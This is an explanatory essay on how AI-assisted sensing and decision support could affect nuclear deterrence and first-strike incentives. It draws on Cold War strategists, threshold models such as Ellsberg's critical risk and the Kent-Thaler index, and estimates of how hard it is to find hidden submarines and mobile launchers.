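# Deterrence stability and detection assumptions in AI-enabled military competition

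## What mutual deterrence is and what it assumes

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. The idea is older than nuclear weapons, but its modern vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy, where two states could ruin each other and each holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. This mutual deterrence depends on each side's estimates of what the other can detect and how well the weapons and defences would work. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change both estimates. Software that finds patterns in satellite images or sonar recordings could help a state find its rival's hidden forces or recognise an attack sooner. Whether that makes war more or less likely depends on which estimate changes and who learns of the change. The terms for distinguishing these cases come largely from an American debate of the 1950s.

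### Why possession alone does not deter

A state can deter a rival by punishment, which means threatening unacceptable damage after an attack, or by denial, which means convincing the rival that the attack will not succeed without unacceptable losses. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, cites Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* for this distinction, and Schaub (2009) put it in terms of expected value. The rival compares the expected value of defying with that of complying, and is deterred if defying is worth less. Denial lowers the expected benefits of defiance, and punishment raises the expected losses.

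The threat of punishment deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate afterwards. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued this against many Western commentators of the time, who took that ability for granted and treated the nuclear balance as automatic: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the rival's weapons before they can be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage, and survivability is the chance that a weapon is still usable after a first strike.

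Wohlstetter criticized, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the chance that any one bomber would escape destruction, even in a shelter that could survive inside the fireball, at about one in a million. A simple calculation gives the same order of magnitude. The Russians could fire a thousand missiles at each bomber. If each missile had only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying the bomber, independently of the others, the bomber's chance of surviving would be 0.986 to the power of 1,000, or a little under one in a million.

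The real American force was much larger than Rovere's ten bombers, but it had the same weakness. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson 2013), a collection of essays, describes a study that Wohlstetter had led for the Air Force a few years earlier. In a crisis, the bombers would fly to bases in Europe to refuel and load their bombs, where they would be parked close together, near the fuel tanks and within Soviet reach. Wohlstetter calculated that a Soviet attack with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each would destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers deployed overseas. Buying more bombers was a poor remedy because a squadron with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, while the missile to destroy it cost perhaps $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

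Such a strike is an example of counterforce, which means attacking the rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Strategists disagreed about this possibility from the start. In 1946, Bernard Brodie expected atomic bombs to be used on cities and thought surprise would be of little use, since retaliation would follow anyway. William Borden, in the same year, expected a "war-between-the-bases" in which each side would first attack the other's means of retaliation.

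Survival is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force. The force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A weapon has to clear every wartime hurdle, so the chances multiply. For example, if 100 weapons each have an 80 percent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles, about 33 destroy their targets. If the chance of survival alone falls to 10 percent, only about four do. Sheltering the targets can reduce the damage just as severely. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, and that good blast shelters would raise the requirement to about 60. A force that does well at one hurdle can also do badly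 at another. Missile submarines (nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles) were likely to survive an attack but had unreliable communications, because an enemy could jam the long-distance links or destroy the stations that sent the order to retaliate.

A force that the enemy can destroy on the ground may provoke war rather than deter it. Wohlstetter expected this of weapons such as the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States was about to station in Europe. They would be too close to the Soviet Union to survive an attack, but they could take part in a surprise attack, and Soviet planners would have trouble telling whether they were meant for that or for deterrence. He and Fred Hoffman had already called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation" in an internal RAND paper of 1954.

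American policy in those years partly supports the argument. President Eisenhower's war plans relied on launching the bombers at the first notice of a Soviet attack because, as he explained, they could be called back once in the air but might never take off if left on the ground. A government with an exposed force did lean towards early use. But Colby and Gerson give two causes for the policy, and one was the intention to use early nuclear strikes to defend Western Europe against larger conventional armies, so the episode does not isolate the effect of vulnerability.

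Some military commentators of the time thought the uncertainty of nuclear war would deter anyone. Wohlstetter replied that they had confused the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. A defender's ignorance of how accurate the attacker's missiles are does not deter an attacker who knows their accuracy and can choose when to strike. His reply does not apply to an attacker who cannot tell whether its own strike would work. That attacker has a good reason to wait, but better sensors and software might reduce its uncertainty.

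### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

In Wohlstetter's worst case, both sides had exposed forces. He compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever shoots first may escape unhurt and whoever waits has little hope. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. The definition includes fear of war because deterrence depends on each government judging a first strike riskier than waiting. A government that expects a disastrous defeat or an attack may judge the opposite. The economist Thomas Schelling later modeled how such fears reinforce each other.

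Arms-race stability means that neither side feels forced to build more or different weapons. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) attributes to Edward Warner a definition of "strategic stability" as the absence of incentives both to use nuclear weapons first and to build up a nuclear force. It calls this one of the narrowest definitions, and New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* calls it the most common among nuclear specialists.

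One condition can hold without the other. If a state that fears for its missiles doubles their number, and enough of them would now survive an attack, crisis stability improves. But its rival then faces twice as many missiles and may build more of its own. Two states could also stop building altogether while both kept small, exposed forces, which would give each a reason to strike first in a crisis. In the late 1950s the US Navy claimed that its submarines would solve both problems, since a small force that could survive made a large arsenal unnecessary and would let leaders "gain time to think in periods of tension", as Admiral Arleigh Burke put it. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money at the time, but its argument does not depend on that motive.

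Some governments want less stability than they could have. The historian Francis Gavin (*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*) points out that the United States had promised to defend West Berlin and other allies against stronger conventional forces, and that this promise was hard to keep if the United States accepted mutual vulnerability. Schelling himself advised President Kennedy in 1961 that the point of any nuclear use over Berlin should be to raise the risk to the Soviet Union. A state with such commitments has reason to seek an advantage over its rival's forces, including through AI, even when it understands the danger.

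### Three kinds of detection

Locating forces means finding and tracking a rival's hidden weapons, such as missile submarines at sea or mobile ballistic missile launchers. Attack warning means detecting that an attack has begun. Verification means checking whether a rival is breaking an agreement such as New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026. All three can be called surveillance, but they affect a rivalry differently.

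Better attack warning can make a rivalry more stable. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that software which recognises a missile launch faster could restore some of the time that faster missiles take away, giving leaders a chance to spot a false alarm. The benefit depends on the software's accuracy as well as its speed, and on how leaders use the extra minutes. If a state practises launch on warning, firing back when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed, a faster false alarm could lead it to start a war sooner.

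Locating an adversary's hidden forces, by contrast, tends to weaken deterrence. Horowitz describes drones that monitor mobile launchers, and seabed sensors that could detect submarines in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The side that has these systems sees an ordinary military advantage, but the other side sees a threat to its second-strike capability, whatever the owner intends. A government that expects to lose its hidden forces has a reason to use them early.

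Verifying a rival's forces can also reveal how to attack them, as the "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 showed. Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air, so that each could be confident the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet Union refused, arguing among other things that a party with such information could use it for a surprise attack of its own. The objection was partly tactical, but it was sound, because a photograph that verifies the number of bombers on a base also shows where the base is.

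Wohlstetter's objection to the same plan was that the flights would have provided little warning of an attack. Missiles and alert bombers needed so little visible preparation that photographs from 40,000 feet could not reveal an intention to use them. He did think that photographs could help check an exchange of information about bases. He added that verification gets harder as the permitted forces get smaller and more exposed, because a cheat would then gain a decisive advantage by hiding only a few weapons. Minor violations matter less when forces are survivable, which makes an agreement easier to check.

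Whether an attack would succeed also depends on effectiveness, meaning how reliably a weapon or defence works after sensors have detected the target. A commander who knows where a mobile launcher is must still pass the position to a weapon, and the launcher may have driven off before the weapon arrives. A disarming strike would have to hit every launcher at nearly the same time, across a large country and against an opponent trying to hide them. If an attacker could locate 90 of 100 launchers and destroy half of those it located, 55 would survive. Locating all 100 would still leave 50, while destroying all 90 it located would leave 10, so this attacker would gain far more from better weapons than from better sensors.

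### The chain of beliefs

Governments act on what they believe about survivability, so deterrence between two states, A and B, depends on their beliefs as well as their forces. Deterrence is secure on A's side if A's forces would survive a first strike, B knows this, and B knows that A knows it. For mutual deterrence to be secure, the same must be true with A and B reversed.

Each link prevents a different mistake. If A doubts that its forces would survive, it may launch them early for fear of losing them. If B doubts that A's forces would survive, it may strike first in the mistaken belief that the attack would work. The last link matters because, even if B is sure that A's forces would survive, it may suspect that A is not sure. B must then worry that A will attack out of fear, and may decide to move first. Schelling concluded that the United States had to reassure the Soviet Union "through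 his own eyes" that no deliberate attack was coming. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in the 1960s, applied the same reasoning when senators asked why he was pleased that the Soviets were making their forces harder to destroy. He answered that the Soviets could not think of attacking the United States unless they felt vulnerable themselves.

There is little evidence of how Soviet leaders reasoned. Colby and Gerson note that American strategists largely assumed Soviet leaders would respond to vulnerability as they themselves would, and that the relevant Soviet archives remain closed. One public statement fits that assumption. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that if both air forces sent up armed bombers whenever meteors or electronic disturbances appeared on their radars, the two formations could meet over the Arctic and each side could conclude that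 a real attack was under way.

Deterrence can break down even if the forces themselves don't change. Horowitz describes a common cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later, after disappointments, trust it too little. A government that overrates a rival's AI-assisted search could lose confidence that its submarines can stay hidden, and respond by readying its other forces to launch at short notice. If the rival instead had an effective search method and kept it secret, the government would go on believing its submarines were safe when they could in fact be found.

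### What "AI-enabled" covers

Horowitz uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the use of machines for tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. Four military uses matter for deterrence. Pattern recognition in sensor data serves all three kinds of detection. Decision support means programs that sort intelligence, estimate what an opponent is doing or suggest responses. Some of these programs are close to nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, computers and links through which leaders decide on nuclear use and order it. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection in which Horowitz's essay appears, says that decision-support programs may help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis, but warns that they may have been trained on unrealistic data because there are so few nuclear crises to learn from.

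Autonomous vehicles and weapons include drones that search for an opponent's forces and, potentially, vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. An uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for years might strengthen a small country's second-strike capability, but it would have no crew to notice a mistake. AI-assisted weapons research uses AI to design better sensors, weapons or defences. It comes earlier than the other uses, so it could change the effectiveness of a whole force before a rival has any deployed system to observe.

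A state's confidence in its deterrent may also affect how it uses AI. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to be cautious about AI in nuclear systems, and states that feel exposed, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. If he is right, better ways of locating nuclear forces would push the most nervous governments towards the riskiest uses of AI. His prediction comes from theory, and he says militaries have not gone far enough in bringing AI into nuclear systems for anyone to test it.

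## When striking first looks safer than waiting

Two governments can end up in a war that neither wants because each fears the other is about to start it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to fire first. Governments face the same problem if a surprise attack carries an advantage. Schelling called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

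### Whether fear feeds on itself

It seems natural that such fears would multiply, with each side's small temptation to strike growing as it thinks about what the other is thinking. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation. He first tried listing the probabilities one by one: the chance that the rival wants to attack, the chance that the rival thinks we want to, and so on. This didn't work because each number was a separate guess. So he gave each player a single chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or motives that others had misjudged. Both players knew both chances and could work out the other probabilities from them.

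In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking when it should not, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. Above 50 percent, attacking is worth more than waiting. If one side's chance is 80 percent and the other's is still 20, the side with the 20 percent chance does better to attack in self-defence. The other side can foresee this and attacks too.

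In this model, thinking about the other side's fears adds nothing to the original risk below the tipping point, and war is certain above it. To get a gradual spiral, Schelling had to change how the players decide. A nervous householder becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, which frightens the burglar in turn. A committee can behave similarly if its members have different thresholds, since a majority for war becomes more likely as the danger grows. Even a calm government with an imperfect warning system may respond to greater danger by accepting weaker evidence of an attack, which makes a mistaken launch more likely and gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

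### A threshold for striking first

Suppose a government loses F if it strikes first, counting the damage from retaliation, S if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If p is the probability that the rival will strike, the government's expected loss is pS if it waits and F if it strikes. It does better to strike when pS is greater than F, that is, when p is greater than F/S. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the research organisation RAND, worked out a more general version and, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), called the threshold the "critical risk".

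If S is 100 and F is 90, the threshold is 0.9, and the government should wait unless it is almost sure that an attack is coming. If F is 20 instead, the threshold is 0.2. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of attack would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though its rival is no more hostile in the second.

Better ways of locating forces lower F. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons, each surviving weapon does one point of damage, and the attacker destroys every weapon it finds. An attacker that finds 10 weapons suffers 90 points of damage, and one that finds 80 suffers 20. S stays at 100 because a rival that goes first can use its whole force. In practice F would fall more slowly, since the rival would aim its surviving weapons at the most valuable targets. If damage rose with the square root of the number of weapons, the last 20 would still do about 45 points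 of damage and the threshold would be 0.45. These figures also overstate the benefit of striking first, because an attacker may not destroy every weapon it finds.

Having better sensors may make a side less safe. Suppose A has them and B does not, so that A's threshold is 0.2 and B's is 0.9, and each side has a 30 percent chance of attacking when it should not. A now prefers to strike. B would otherwise wait, but it can predict this, so its estimate of the probability that A will attack rises to nearly 1 and it prefers to strike too. If both thresholds had stayed at 0.9, both sides would have waited.

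Schelling concluded that a government can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the two governments to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

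The threshold also falls if S rises. Ellsberg's example was exposed American missiles in Europe, the kind that had worried Wohlstetter. They would add far more to an American first strike than to American retaliation. If they raised S for the Soviet Union from 100 to 150 and F only from 60 to 61, the Soviet threshold would drop from 0.6 to about 0.4. The American threshold would drop too, since the United States would suffer less if it struck first. Someone who asked only whether the missiles would increase Soviet losses from striking first would have counted them as a small improvement. Ellsberg preferred submarines and protected or mobile missiles, which would increase those losses without adding much to an American first strike.

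### What the model leaves out

The formula F/S assumes that a government that decides to strike always strikes first. If both sides might launch at once, and each then suffered the average of F and S, the threshold in the second example would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. It rises because a government has less to gain from striking quickly if it may already be too late to strike first, but it is still low.

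The model also doesn't include time. Schelling showed that if players take turns, the relevant risk is the total over all remaining turns. If the chance of attack is 2 percent each week, the cumulative chance passes 20 percent in the twelfth week, so a long crisis can become dangerous even if no single week looks alarming.

F is also an average. A value of 20 could mean a certain loss of 20, or a four-in-five chance of escaping unharmed and a one-in-five chance of losing 100. Many leaders who would accept the certain loss might refuse the gamble. To account for this, Ellsberg measured outcomes in utilities, numbers that already reflect how a decision-maker feels about gambles, but nobody can calculate those from a count of missiles. p is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the rival believes about F, S and p. Ellsberg called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions"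 and said it could not provide answers.

### The Kent–Thaler measure

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, developed a way to compare striking first with the risk of being struck first that analysts could apply to real forces. Kent thought leaders in a crisis would make this comparison. American planners usually compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose if nothing happened, which made deterrence look easy. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Kent and David Thaler then developed an index of it in the 1989 RAND report *First-Strike Stability*. Kent describes the work in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

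The calculation starts with the attacker's choice of counterforce targets. Submarines in port come first because one warhead can destroy many weapons there. Bombers on the ground are next, then missiles in hardened silos, and finally the areas where submarines patrol or bombers are in flight, where each warhead would destroy the fewest weapons. The calculation then gives the number of weapons each side would have left to use against the other's "value", Kent's term for a country's population, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad.

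A curve then converts weapons into damage. It flattens out because the later weapons hit less important targets. In Kent's estimates, 2,000 weapons could damage 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, which was more spread out. The cost of a war to one side is

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − rival's damage).

The factor of 0.3 reflects Kent's assumption that each government cares more about limiting its own losses than about hurting its rival. If both sides suffer 70 percent damage, the cost to each is 0.70 + (0.3 × 0.30) = 0.79. For each side, the analyst divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios to get the index. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first. The index falls to 0 if either side's cost of going first is zero.

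Each ratio is F/S calculated with Kent's costs, so the index is the product of the two sides' thresholds. The following figures are invented and assume two identical sides.

| | Exposed forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the side that strikes first | 60% | 78% |
| Damage to the side that strikes second | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of going first | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Cost of going second | 0.92 | 0.87 |
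| First cost divided by second | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Index | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The choice of 0.3 matters little in this example. The index for exposed forces would be 0.56 with a factor of 0 and 0.44 with a factor of 1, both far below the index for survivable forces. A more serious weakness is that lopsided and balanced rivalries can have the same index. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2 give an index of 0.18, and so do two thresholds of about 0.42, although in the lopsided case only one side has much to gain from going first. Kent used the index to compare alternative forces and did not treat its absolute level as meaningful.

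The index also leaves out p, so it measures how sensitive a crisis would be to fear but not how afraid the leaders are. Kent kept first-strike stability separate from crisis stability because crisis stability also depends on stress, unclear information and misread intentions, which he did not think anyone could quantify.

Kent found that putting forces on alert in a crisis makes a first strike less attractive, because submarines at sea and mobile missiles outside their garrisons are harder to destroy. This runs against the common assumption that alerts make war more likely. His result is correct about the weapons' survivability, but a rival that sees submarines leave port may also raise its estimate of p. The alert helps only if the gain in survivability outweighs the rival's added fear. Kent preferred forces that are survivable every day, partly because no one has to decide to put them on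 alert in a crisis.

By this measure, the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable. Kent and colleagues found that cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might harm it, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally make matters worse. A defence that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it lowers F much as better sensors do. They accepted that a small defence against third countries or accidental launches might do no harm.

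### Backing down

So far each government has had only two choices, to strike or to wait. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first has advantages. He identified four general conditions that ensure stability, and concluded that the usual reasoning overemphasizes first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

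A crisis can be stable despite such an advantage if a government has the option of backing down. Suppose it can end the crisis with a concession that amounts to a loss of 40, and that S is again 100. If F is 90, the government waits while p is below 0.4 and concedes when p is higher. It never strikes, because conceding is always a smaller loss than striking, so its rival has less reason to fear a desperate attack. But if better sensors reduce F to 20, striking becomes the smaller loss, and the government prefers to strike once p passes 0.2.

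A concession of 10 would still be a smaller loss than striking, provided that it ended the danger. If a 15 percent chance of attack remained afterwards, the average loss from conceding would be 25, and the government would again prefer to strike. So a first-strike advantage is most dangerous when the stakes are too high to concede, or when neither side trusts a concession to end the crisis.

War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that preemptive or preventive motives do not by themselves explain why the sides fail to reach one. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them 10. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting. If striking first adds five percentage points to the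 chance of winning, the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. With a ten-point advantage, only an even split is left, and with a larger one, there is no split that both would keep. According to *Preemptive War*, a page of course notes from Game Theory 101, first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war, but even small ones narrow the range of settlements and so can contribute to wars that start for other reasons.

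The danger of a nuclear first strike may also make leaders more careful about starting a smaller war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the probability of conventional war. Better sensors might then lead to fewer crises while making each one more dangerous, and the overall risk of nuclear war could still rise. For example, ten crises with a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each carry a total risk of about 10 percent, while two crises with a 10 percent chance each carry about 19 percent.

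### How leaders have behaved

One objection is that real leaders have not acted like the players in these models. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although it could expect to lose that advantage. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study of American policy, reports that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing, and that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments feared war and neither struck.

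A defender of the model can reply that it often predicts restraint. If leaders regard even a few nuclear explosions in their own cities as intolerable, F stays close to S, and they should wait unless they are nearly certain of an attack. Kent's results suggest this was the situation in the 1980s. The model can also account for moral aversion by counting it as a harm of striking first, on top of the expected damage.

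If a larger F can explain any case of restraint, as this reply suggests, then no case of restraint can disprove the model, and its success in explaining the Cold War is not much evidence for it. The model is more reliable when it compares two situations, for example in showing that a force that a rival can find is more dangerous than the same force well hidden. The Cold War also provides few cases in which leaders thought an attack likely and believed that they could disarm their opponent, so it hardly tests the model under the conditions where its prediction is most alarming.

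### Preemption and preventive war

Preemption means striking because an attack seems imminent, within hours or days. Preventive war means starting a war now because the balance of power is shifting against the attacker, and a later war or a later peace would be worse. A state may start a preventive war even if it thinks its rival has no plans to attack.

The simple model describes preemption, because it assumes that a government loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Ellsberg allowed for peace becoming less valuable, for example through lost allies or unrest at home. If N is the loss a government expects from waiting when nobody attacks, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). With F at 60 and S at 100, the threshold is 0.6 if N is 0 and 0.2 if N is 50. If N is greater than 60, the government prefers to strike even when it sees no chance of an attack.

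A growing lead in AI would mainly give the state that is behind a motive for preventive war. That state may expect its rival's sensors and weapons to keep improving until its own forces are exposed and it has to accept whatever the rival demands. In the model, its N is rising. The leading state has reason to wait, since its position improves with time. If it expected to lose its lead, it would also have a motive for preventive war, as the United States did before the first Soviet nuclear test.

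Preemption could follow in a crisis. The leading state may worry that its rival will attack while it still can, which raises p. If the leading state's sensors have already lowered F, it may prefer to strike on little evidence. The weaker state can see this and has a reason to move earlier.

The preventive motive depends on demanding beliefs. The weaker state must expect its rival's lead to last and to turn into usable military power, and it must think that a war now would do it less harm than living with that lead. If the leading state has survivable nuclear forces, the weaker state's loss from attacking (F) may be 90, and its loss from living with the lead (N) would have to be greater than 90 to justify an attack without any sign of danger. Survivable forces of its own would give the weaker state less to fear from falling behind. They would not remove every preventive motive, since a state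 may also fear losing its economic or political independence. Reassurance that no attack is imminent would do little for a government with that fear, because it worries about how its rival will use the advantage in later years.

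## Finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers

How much an attacker would gain by striking first depends largely on how many of its rival's hidden weapons it can find. Seawater blocks light and radar, so a missile submarine at depth is nearly invisible from above. A mobile launcher on an open road is easy to see from above, so it relies on moving to avoid being found.

### From a faint signal to a target

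To locate a hidden weapon, an attacker has to search the right area, detect a signal, identify what caused it, track the weapon continuously, and pass on its position before it goes out of date. If any of these steps fails, the weapon may survive.

AI could help with every step from searching for a submarine or mobile launcher to targeting it. Software can use records of past movements to suggest where to look first, pick out a faint engine tone in a sonar recording, or tell a launcher from a lorry in a radar image. It can also combine images, sonar and intercepted radio signals into one estimated track and send that track to a weapon within seconds. But it can't recover information that the sensors never collected.

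False alarms are a large part of why submarines are hard to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that a sonar system has to test its data thousands or millions of times an hour, each time classifying a sound as a submarine or as noise. A system that makes a million tests an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000 tests will produce ten false alarms an hour, even if there is no submarine within hundreds of kilometres. The operators can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss the quietest submarines, the ones they most want to find. Better software reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

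Each false alarm also slows the search. If a vessel picks up one false contact for every ten hours of searching and needs an hour to check it, the search takes about 10 percent longer. If it picks up two for every hour of searching, the search takes three times as long.

Tracking is harder than detecting because the software has to work out which contacts come from the same target. Several false alarms in a row can look like the path of a real submarine. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its target however much computing power it has. Combining the raw recordings from many sensors before deciding what they contain works better for weak signals, but it requires moving all that data, which is difficult under water and easy for an enemy to disrupt.

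### How quickly a position goes out of date

If an attacker loses sight of a target that moves at speed v, after a delay t the target could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt, which has an area of π(vt)².

| Time since last sighting | Launcher at 60 km/h | Submarine at 9 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 13 km² | 0.3 km² |
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 7 km² |
| 1 hour | 11,300 km² | 254 km² |
| 6 hours | 407,000 km² | 9,200 km² |

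The area a mobile launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time since it was photographed, so cutting that delay from ten minutes to two makes the area 25 times smaller. AI could help most against launchers by shortening this delay, since software can check an image much faster than a human analyst. But if satellite images are an hour apart, the launcher has an hour to move between them, even if the software reads each one instantly.

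Submarines are slower than mobile launchers, but so are the vessels that hunt them. Suppose an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines, can hear its target from 10 kilometres away. If it reaches the target's last known position within about an hour, the target is still close enough to hear. If it arrives after six hours, it has 9,200 km² to search. Moving quietly at 10 km/h, the attack submarine covers 200 km² an hour, so a single sweep takes about 46 hours, and the target keeps moving during that time.

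The circle is an upper limit because it assumes the target can move equally well in every direction. On a single road with no junctions, a launcher that disappeared ten minutes ago is somewhere on a 20-kilometre stretch, which a drone could check quickly. Each junction adds road to search, and a launcher that can drive off-road is harder to confine.

A tunnel can protect a mobile launcher even when the attacker knows which tunnel it entered, because the attacker may be unable to destroy it there or to tell which exit it will use. But the launcher can't fire from inside the tunnel, and an attacker that blocks the entrances may put it out of action for a while. Decoys give the attacker more vehicles to track. If a launcher and four convincing copies leave a base in different directions, the attacker has to follow all five.

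Chokepoints are narrow waters that a submarine must pass through to reach the open ocean, so an attacker can wait there instead of searching. The main route from China's northern seas into the Pacific is the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American listening equipment could hear submarines there. It estimated that a large array fixed to the seabed and listening across a broad band of frequencies had a range of 5 to 52 kilometres against a slow submarine. At the longest range, three arrays could cover the strait, but at the shortest it would take 25. An array towed behind a ship had a range of only 1 to 6 kilometres against the same submarine.

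### Searching a whole sea

An attacker with no recent sighting has to search the entire patrol area. Stefanick worked through an example that fits either Russia or China. Five missile submarines are hiding in 3 million km² of sea, and the United States sends ten attack submarines to find them. Each attack submarine hears every target within 10 kilometres and never has a false alarm. The Americans know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, and nobody interferes with the search.

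One full sweep takes 63 days and would find all the missile submarines if they stayed still. Because they move, they may enter water that the hunters have already checked. The chance of finding a given submarine by time t is then roughly 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is 63 days. This chance is 63 percent after 63 days and 95 percent after about 190 days, but it never reaches 100 percent.

The attacker presumably wants to find all five. Even after 180 days, the chance of having done so is 77 percent (0.95 to the power of 5). After 60 days it is about 10 percent, and the chance of having found only one or two is 28 percent.

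Most of these assumptions favour the hunter. The two exceptions are that it starts with no sightings and has only ten vessels. With 100 equally capable searchers, the 180 days would shrink to 18. An attacker could also avoid the search by following each submarine from port, as American attack submarines often did with Soviet ones during the Cold War. Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten a fleet, but it would occupy much of the American attack submarine force, starting in peacetime.

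Following a submarine quietly is also harder than it used to be. A vessel that only listens can detect the direction of a sound but not its distance, so it has to manoeuvre to locate the target. That worked when American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones and could move faster without being heard. Stefanick doesn't expect the United States to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

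### What new sensors could add

Navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines because it travels well in water. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) notes that light and radio waves penetrate seawater to between a few centimetres and 100 metres, while sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres and sometimes thousands.

The most recent study of whether new technology could change this, Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), found that only one of the technologies in the debate, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection. Sanchez, who has a doctorate in nuclear engineering from MIT, thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. An abstract for an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, gives his reasons for each technology.

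Quantum sensors, in Stefanick's view, do not solve the problem that limits detection today. Quantum magnetometers, which measure tiny changes in the Earth's magnetic field, get the most attention. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* suggests that they could allow a submarine to be tracked and targeted. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the field, but Stefanick points out that the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance and is normally detectable at about 1 kilometre. A sensor ten times as sensitive would therefore have only 2.15 times the range. Some people claim that quantum sensors could reach 6 kilometres, which would require more than 200 times the sensitivity. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural variation. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis, gives this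 as one reason such sensors are unlikely to upset nuclear deterrence.

Sanchez reaches the same conclusion about advanced acoustic sensors. A better microphone also picks up background noise better. Active sonar avoids part of the problem by sending out a pulse and detecting the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it has time to leave.

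Lidar, which sends laser pulses into the sea and measures the light that returns, would need technical advances far beyond what Sanchez finds plausible to find submarines. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass. Clouds, which cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would block many of those pulses. Anything else about 10 metres across would produce a false contact.

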